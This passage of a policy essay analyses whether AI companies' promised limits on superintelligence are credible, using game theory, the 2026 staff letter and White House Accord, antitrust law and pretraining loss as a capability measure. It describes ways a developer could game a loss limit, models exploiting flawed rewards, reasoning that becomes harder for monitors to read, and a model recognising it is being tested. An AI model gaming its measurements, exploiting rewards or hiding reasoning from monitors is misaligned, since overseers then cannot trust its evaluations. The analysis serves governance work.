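Critics offer a less flattering explanation for the same statements. When Amodei called in June 2026 for the government to be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance and was using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. A warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises its power. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities and offered it to selected technology partners instead. This precaution was costly, but it would also have been very effective advertising.

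OpenAI has faced a nearly opposite charge, that it talks about rules in order to avoid them. In the same month, it published a paper of policy ideas for the arrival of superintelligence. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He thought its proposals were so sweeping that they would not happen without heavy political effort, and he saw little sign of that effort. Goldman also reports that Brockman was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Seven months later, Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. Someone can consistently oppose a state law and support a shared international limit. Still, under the logic of costly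 signals, the donations are better evidence than the essay of what he wanted from lawmakers at the time, because only the donations cost him money.

Not all the outside experts in Goldman's article were hostile. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that has clashed with OpenAI over state legislation, thought the paper was a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones and liked its ideas on auditing and incident reporting. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, said the document shouldn't be dismissed just because OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. She is right that a self-interested proposal can be good, since a company may profit from a rule that also protects the public. Even if the paper is marketing, as critics charge, that motive doesn't settle whether OpenAI will keep its word.

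The best evidence of a company's intentions is how it lobbies on the clause of a bill that would enforce its own promise. Accepting a penalty F for breaking the promise should cost little for a developer that means to keep it, since it expects never to pay, but will be expensive for one that wants to keep its options open. Supporting the clause is therefore close to an ideal costly signal, provided that the clause would bind the company itself. A company using promises as cover would oppose the clause or try to make it ineffective. One seeking protection from competitors would support rules that burden smaller firms most and lose interest in rules aimed at the largest models, including its own.

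An honest developer might also object to the clause if the regulator seemed likely to punish it by mistake or if the clause did not bind its rivals. But the developer could then say what wording it would accept, and lawmakers could offer that wording.

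## Can stated limits help rival developers hold back together?

Altman, Brockman and Amodei all want limits that the leading companies would share. One company's stated limit could help bring about shared limits even if it does not bind that company, as long as it makes rivals more willing to hold back. Whether it can do this depends on what each developer would do if it expected the others to stop.

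### Two games between two developers

Suppose two developers must each choose to hold back or race, and neither can see the other's choice in time to react. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

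Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival holding back. The developer's expected payoff is then 4p if it holds back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p if it races. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3. The two choices are equally good at p = 2/3.

If a lone racer instead gets 5, racing has an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This exceeds the 4p expected from holding back by 2 − p, which is at least 1 for any p. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whatever it believes about its rival. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers race and get 2, although both would get 4 if they both held back.

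| One developer's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back (either game) | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| Race (stag hunt) | 3 | 2 | 2 + p |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 5 | 2 | 2 + 3p |

Whether the payoff is 3 or 5 depends on how much a developer values getting far ahead by itself. A developer is in the stag hunt if it expects a rushed superintelligence to go wrong even for its maker, and in the prisoner's dilemma if it expects to manage the risk and win the market. Two developers with the same technology could disagree about which game they are playing.

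Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts the companies in the second group because, it argues, none of them can risk slowing down alone. But a developer that holds back alone gets 0 in both games, so refusing to do so is consistent with either. The games differ in whether a developer would slow down if it were sure that the others had. Amodei suggests that Anthropic would, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

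More rivals make it harder to hold back together, even in a stag hunt. Suppose a developer has five rivals, any one of which could ruin the outcome by racing, and it will hold back only if there is roughly a 2/3 chance that all five will too. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must think each rival is about 92% likely to hold back, since 0.92^5 is roughly 2/3.

### What an announcement can add

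In the stag hunt, each developer prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. For example, strangers who have to meet in a city but have not agreed on a place tend to go to its best-known landmark. A published limit could serve as a focal point by singling out one of the many stopping points developers might choose. It does not help in the prisoner's dilemma, where each developer prefers to race whatever it expects the other to do.

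In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann raised an objection that applies even to the stag hunt. A developer that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to believe its pledge to hold back. A developer that plans to hold back also wants to be believed, because it gets 4 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival races. Both kinds of developer would therefore publish the same pledge, so a rival learns nothing from it.

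The objection is weaker if the developer has not yet decided what to do. Once it expects its rival to believe the pledge, its best choice is to keep it, because it gets 4 by keeping it and 3 by breaking it. Gary Charness tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) and found that messages helped people coordinate when they sent them before choosing what to do, but helped much less when they chose first. Frontier developers are somewhere in between. They have not decided whether to build superintelligence whatever the consequences, but they have already ordered chips and data centres for the next few years, and a rival may reasonably take those orders as a sign that they have chosen.

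### When one developer is behind

In both games, the developers are equals. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman dropped that assumption in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its s is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams, or how much each minds another team winning. A disaster leaves every team with 0.

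In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by a margin Δ and sets its safety level at s. The follower can win only by setting its own safety more than Δ below s, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e), where e measures the enmity between the teams. The follower prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.2, the race ends safely only 20% of the time if the teams are complete enemies (e = 1) and 40% of the time if e is 0.5. If e is 0.2, the leader can be entirely safe.

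Suppose instead that both teams promise to be fully safe. The leader then wins and gains nothing by cheating. The follower gets 1 − e if it keeps its promise and almost 1 − Δ if it breaks it, so it has a reason to cheat whenever the lead (Δ) is smaller than the enmity (e). In a close race between companies that dislike each other, the company in second place is therefore the most likely to break a joint promise. Reducing the enmity, for example by letting the losers share in the winner's profits, would help as much as a larger lead.

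In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams also take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. If two complete enemies have capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.6, the race ends safely 30% of the time when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 20% of the time when both teams know both capabilities. This suggests that publishing capability scores, as OpenAI's chief scientist has done, may not make the race safer. But the teams in the model can't see each other's safety precautions or make enforceable agreements, and information about whether a rival is keeping its word should lead teams to take fewer risks.

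### Experiments with a danger line

*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, reports the closest thing to a direct test of shared limits, though its subject was climate change. People played for real money in groups of ten, and each player could give up to 20 chips to a common pot. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the rest €1 each, and every chip in the pot paid 5 cents to each player. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15 in a "catastrophe". Before giving anything, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

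When players knew the threshold, they faced something like the stag hunt. An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. A player who expected the others to give their shares could pay €6 to avoid losing €15.

Barrett and Dannenberg then told other groups only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each additional chip cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent payment, a chip that cost its contributor €1 returned 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 in total. Everyone gained if everyone contributed, but each player did better by keeping their own chips, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

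Groups that knew the threshold for avoiding catastrophe mostly reached it, and uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. When players were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. They still proposed ambitious targets but gave much less than they had pledged.

In a second experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain width. With the payoffs above, that width is about 16 chips. If the range is w chips wide, a chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the player who gives it. This is less than the €1 it costs once w exceeds about 16, so knowing roughly where the danger lies is not enough to make giving a chip worthwhile for that player.

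Neither OpenAI's nor Amodei's proposal for superintelligence specifies a numerical limit, which makes it harder for rivals to hold back together. Nobody knows at what capability people would lose control, so each developer can tell itself that the danger lies a little beyond its next model. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who didn't know where the danger began made pledges that seemed sincere and then broke them.

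If companies agreed on a number, breaches would be easier to identify, but rivals or a government would still have to penalize them. In the laboratory experiments, the catastrophe was the penalty for crossing the threshold. A developer that slightly exceeded an agreed figure would suffer no such automatic penalty, and every company would know this. Research that narrowed down where the danger begins might do more for cooperation than further pledges, which is one good argument for Amodei's plan to spend extra time studying today's models.

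The participants were strangers playing for a few euros. A handful of AI companies that constantly watch one another might cooperate better than they did, or might cooperate worse because much more than €15 depends on winning.

### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison later counted 1,324 names. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the letter came days after the same companies championed openness. The signatories wrote that companies and countries faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

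The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. By that count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

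Nobody who signed the letter agreed to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks it was masterfully worded because people who disagree about whether to slow AI today could all support having the option later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, called the letter "softpedaling" and objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean almost anything. Both are describing the same trade-off, since the wording that attracted so many signatures also leaves unclear what each signatory would accept when it came time to decide whether to slow down.

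Even so, the letter is better evidence about p than another company essay. Aumann's objection assumes that the sender gains if a rival is fooled, and an engineer at OpenAI gains much less than OpenAI does from misleading Anthropic. A company whose best researchers have publicly asked for the means to slow down may also find it harder to race when its rivals have stopped. But the letter is weak evidence about companies where few staff signed, and those companies matter most in the stag hunt with several rivals.

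The failure of an earlier letter is a reason not to expect too much. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. The letter collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused.

### The White House Accord

The most formal joint promise of 2026 came two months later, on 29 September, when President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Accord's name is misleading because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Accord therefore covers today's frontier models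 and has no special provision for AI far more capable than people.

The companies agreed to set up four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks into systems it was not meant to enter
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
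- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

None of the Accord's four layers limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it, so a developer could honour all four while racing as hard as it can. The Accord is therefore not an agreement to hold back in the sense used in the two games, although its auditors could later check compliance with one.

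Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it created no new legal duties. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg proposed the idea and circulated the draft after a conversation with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

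David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Serious arguments support this claim. Developers know their own systems better than any regulator does, and six companies that disagree bitterly about risk accepted one short list of practices that they could start on at once. Zuckerberg presented the list as "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Amodei also called it "a start", though he probably wanted it to lead to a different outcome. The signatories also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, interpret as allowing for future regulation.

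Critics can argue that the companies gave up little. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that broke the agreement, and noted that companies could apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. A company that promises to do what it already does gives up nothing, so the promise is little evidence of whether it would hold back under pressure.

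The government has followed up more than critics might have expected. Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter on 15 October and began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One group of officials is working on the Accord and another on a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

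On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the Accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. The wording is softer for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" convene by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

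No deadline had passed by 6 December, so the only evidence of implementation is a schedule. That is still an improvement, because outsiders will be able to check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. "Morally binding" may understate the pressure on the companies. The administration had spent the summer restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, and Anthropic suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). A company might keep a voluntary promise to a government with that power, but it would do so to please the White House, which currently wants the companies to build faster.

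### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer unwilling to hold back alone can promise to hold back if others do. Anthropic came close to this in June, saying it expected to slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so", provided it could verify their restraint. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes how unusual it is for a market leader to offer to stop work on its most lucrative products on those terms.

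Such a promise can change the prisoner's dilemma if the developers face it repeatedly. Suppose each promises to hold back until it catches the other racing, and to race from then on. A developer that cheats gets 5 a round instead of 4 until its rival notices, and 2 a round afterwards. If the contest has an 80% chance of continuing after each round, cheating brings no gain as long as the rival notices within four rounds. If the chance is 50%, the rival must notice after one. In general, the chance of continuing, raised to the power of the number of rounds the cheating stays hidden, must be at least a third. Developers that expect superintelligence to end the contest soon would therefore need to catch each other very quickly.

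If every developer promises to stop only once it has proof that the others have stopped, all of them can keep racing without breaking their word. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause would need rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Some safety frameworks include the opposite condition, letting a developer relax its safeguards if a rival races ahead.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that avoids the waiting problem by making a pause depend on a test result. Evaluators check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume when they have met safety thresholds set beforehand. Because one company's failed test triggers the pause for all of them, nobody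 has to decide who goes first. However, each company has a reason to test its own models less carefully while hoping that its rivals test carefully, so someone other than the developers would have to run the tests.

### The antitrust obstacle

Developers that agreed to stop together might break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification, such as agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause has this form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

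The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. It is low if each developer decides for itself to pause, because there is no agreement, and highest under a formal pact. In a middle version, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. The features that would make a pause dependable, such as notification, verification and penalties for defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement.

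A safety argument might not protect the developers from antitrust liability. An American association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it on the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and could reasonably tell it not to sign.

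The September Accord avoids most of this antitrust risk, since audits and board committees do not restrict output. Antitrust law may be one reason the accord contains no capability limit, though several signatories would probably have refused one anyway. The law also makes separate public statements more valuable than they first appear. If developers each announced the same limit independently, they might coordinate on it as a focal point without any agreement. However, a court can infer an agreement from matching conduct when other evidence supports it. A public offer to stop if rivals stop is riskier than a plain statement of policy, because it looks more like an invitation to agree.

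Governments could remove much of the legal doubt. Felstead suggests new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. A law that required developers to stop at given thresholds would largely solve the problem, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), so one of the two federal enforcers already takes part in the companies' meetings with the government. His tolerance would not protect the companies from state attorneys general or private lawsuits. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published an appeal for developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" with outside verification, which is the kind of agreement that carries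 the greatest legal risk.

### Developers outside the agreement

Any limit that American companies agreed on among themselves would not cover developers in other countries. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up". The most common argument against a pause has long been that it would give China the lead.

If the leading developers agree to slow down while everyone else continues at the same speed, the extra time they gain for safety work before losing their lead equals the lead itself, however sharply they slow down. Suppose they are nine months ahead and halve their speed. The outsiders catch up after 18 months, during which the leaders make progress that would have taken nine months at their old speed, so they gain nine months. If they stop completely, the outsiders catch up after nine months, and the leaders again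 gain nine. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead over Chinese developers is seldom longer than a year, so a limit that only American companies observe would probably fall short.

The calculation assumes that outsiders' speed doesn't depend on what the leaders do, which is too pessimistic. Developers who are behind often learn from published results, or train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. If the leaders released less, the followers would have less to copy. Restrictions on advanced chips could also slow the followers. A follower catching up may matter less if both sides have had time to make the level it reaches safe.

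A wider agreement would remove the problem instead of postponing it. Some experts quoted by Fortune favour a deal between countries modelled on nuclear arms control, with each side checking the other. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI and signed the July letter, thinks a deal between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Until such a deal exists, American developers could promise to hold back only while outsiders remain, say, six months behind. This promise would be easier to believe because it would lapse when developers had the most to lose by keeping it, but that is also when the race would be closest and, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the chance of disaster highest.

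Open-weight models also make a shared limit harder to keep, because anyone with enough computing power can run them, remove their safeguards or train them further without having promised anything. An agreement could stop its members from publishing weights above some capability, but it could not recall a model already released or bind a developer that had never joined. Willison records that in July Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but insisted that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models. Without such a ban, a shared limit depends on the best open model staying well below it.

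## Could outsiders tell whether a limit had been crossed?

A developer has little to fear from breaking a promise if nobody will notice. To detect a breach of a limit on AI capability, outsiders need a measure of how close a model is to the limit, and enough access to take the measurement or at least check it. Someone other than the developer also has to judge whether the result counts as a breach, because a company close to its own limit will be tempted to interpret the evidence in its own favour.

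OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic's chief scientist replied twelve days later with objections and his own data.

### Loss and perplexity

A language model begins its training by learning to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. The tester does this for every token in a text the model has not seen, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. That average is the pretraining loss, L, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential:

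perplexity = e^L

OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. GPT-3.5 was roughly as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

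The conversion relies on Raschka's account of the units. If OpenAI had used base-2 logarithms, a loss of 0.99 would mean a perplexity of 2.0, so an agreed limit would have to specify the units as well as the number. Because a lower loss is better, the limit would be a loss that developers promise not to go below.

### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all developers should report this number and use it to set shared safety standards. They would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they understood their models' behaviour and had better tools for monitoring it. One such tool might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would also agree on ways to test models and check one another's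 safety claims. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a starting date, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Loss has advantages for this purpose, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It reflects a broad range of abilities in a single number, does not max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and can signal abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. If a dangerous model learns to act on its abilities during that stage, a limit on loss would apply before that learning began.

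OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had excluded from their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had reached 0.732 by November, and Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. At the recent rate, OpenAI would enter that range in about two and a half months. This projection is very rough because it relies on less than a year of data, but it suggests that developers who want a limit above that range have less than a year to negotiate it.

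The acceleration may be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's method of measuring loss produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, noting that OpenAI admits its test set is small (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

Pachocki wrote that the published numbers give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and a rival can use them to estimate how successful OpenAI's recent research has been. Because publishing them put OpenAI at some disadvantage, the data should count as stronger evidence than another essay would. But OpenAI took the measurements itself, on a text that no outsider can see.

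### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, developers can easily manipulate it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

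The first drawback is clear in OpenAI's own figures. The table lists them beside the scores 凤凰网 reports for Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
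| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not published |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the public index, mainly because OpenAI gave it far more reinforcement learning. The best score on the public index rises by about 16.6 points a year, so if the two versions have the same scale, o1 was nearly a year of progress ahead of GPT-4o. A monitor who tracked only loss would have seen almost no difference. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the agreement, but o3, a much stronger model, would not have.

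Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to about 140. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new AI rules in several countries assumed that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

In 2026 the mismatch was reversed. Loss fell much faster than before, but capability indices showed no comparable acceleration. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Whatever the explanation, nobody can currently predict how much capability a given fall in loss will bring.

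### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

The OpenAI and Anthropic pairs come from models that the companies chose to report. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, made a broader estimate using open-weight models, whose loss anyone with the hardware can measure. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a straight-line formula that predicts each model's capability score from its loss and its release date:

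score = a + b × loss + c × date

Ivanov found that models gain 6.9 points a year from everything except better pretraining, a quantity the formula calls c. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with the same loss improved about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The formula explains about 90% of the variation in scores. The results are similar whether Ivanov measures loss on code, web text or other material, which partly answers critics' objection that OpenAI had tested only on code.

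If the estimate carries over to the leading companies, freezing loss would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Over two years, a frontier moving at the open-weight rate would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov says the slowdown could be smaller because companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would presumably put more money and people into everything else. He adds that the estimate may not carry over, and that halving the rate might be the right amount of slowing.

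The estimate implies that a developer could keep its loss fixed for years while its models became more capable, so it might eventually build superintelligence without breaking a limit on loss. Such a limit slows development, but it can mark a stopping point only when combined with a measure of what the finished model can do.

### Making a model look worse than it is

Under a limit on how low a model's loss can go, developers would gain by scoring badly, and Kaplan argues that they would give up almost nothing by doing so. They could change how training winds down, add a second objective alongside text prediction, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished model. Customers never see the pretrained model's loss, so a bad score would not put them off.

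Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to every token containing a Z, but it can still be arbitrarily capable. A developer could raise the loss more subtly by training its model to give one token in every hundred a probability of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2. The average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 500, or about 0.06, which is twice the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. Later training could reverse the increase.

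Capability indices are harder to manipulate in this direction. To lower its score on one, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor would have a reasonable chance of catching the lie. An auditor who could read the training code would probably catch crude tricks with loss as well. Choices with an innocent explanation would be harder to catch, because developers often change their training recipes for good reasons. Mowshowitz considers this the most serious of Kaplan's objections, and writes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the measure is easy to sabotage if companies ignore the spirit of the rules.

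### Would a cap make models more dangerous?

Kaplan's third objection is that a company forced to stop improving its pretraining would apply much more reinforcement learning to a smaller model, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments. If the reward in one of them is flawed, heavy training teaches the model to exploit the flaw, and the habit can spread to other tasks.

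As evidence, Kaplan published misalignment scores from automated audits of four models that went through the same later training. The scores fall as the pretrained model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, where lower is better. He calls this only suggestive. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better score. Mowshowitz thinks Kaplan still takes these scores too literally, though he shares the worry about more reinforcement learning.

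OpenAI fears the opposite danger, that models can do more without writing out their reasoning as loss falls, which leaves monitors less to read. It has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became somewhat harder to follow. Kaplan concedes the point and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. But he says the AI systems used as monitors will also improve with pretraining.

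The disagreement depends on whether hidden reasoning or badly aimed rewards will cause trouble first, and neither company has published evidence that settles this. If a limit covered both stages of training, it would matter less which one causes trouble first.

### Why the two companies' curves don't line up

Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead. Each company tested its models on its own code, and some code is much easier to predict than other code. The companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even on identical text. For example, if two models predict a file equally well, so that the negative logarithms add up to 1,000 for each, but one splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8.

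Outsiders can therefore compare only how each company's curve bends over time, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes. They cannot use the published figures to check whether both companies are respecting the same numerical limit. Even OpenAI's curve may contain a break of this kind, because GPT-4o divides text differently from GPT-4.

The problem looks solvable. Ivanov adjusted his figures for differences in tokens and tested the models on text that appeared after their training data ended. Evaluators could do the same for closed models by running the test inside each company on a secret text. Secrecy matters because a model that had trained on the text would score too well, and a developer that knew the text in advance could make its model score badly.

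Kaplan proposes to keep loss as an early warning and add other measures: a capability index for finished models, tests of how well a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain in it. This is more convincing than any single number, but some of the additions are also becoming less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure. Having several measures also makes it easier for a developer to dismiss the one it failed as unreliable, unless the agreement specifies in advance that failing any one of them counts as crossing the limit.

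Another approach is to measure effort instead of ability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. Their definition deliberately counts too much rather than too little, so that a company gains little by relabelling its work as safety research. Inspectors might find it easier to count chips than to interpret a score. But computing power is becoming a worse measure of ability. Kaplan considers loss a far better guide than the total computing power used in training, and his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations, the threshold in several American AI laws.

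### Models that never leave the company

Anyone can test a released model, at least in its finished form. But a developer can also train a model and use it only in-house, and outsiders may not know it exists. This matters especially for superintelligence, because developers would probably first use a very capable system for research on its successor.

Kaplan's data include three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. They give a rare view of the gap between what the company has built and what it has released.

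| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
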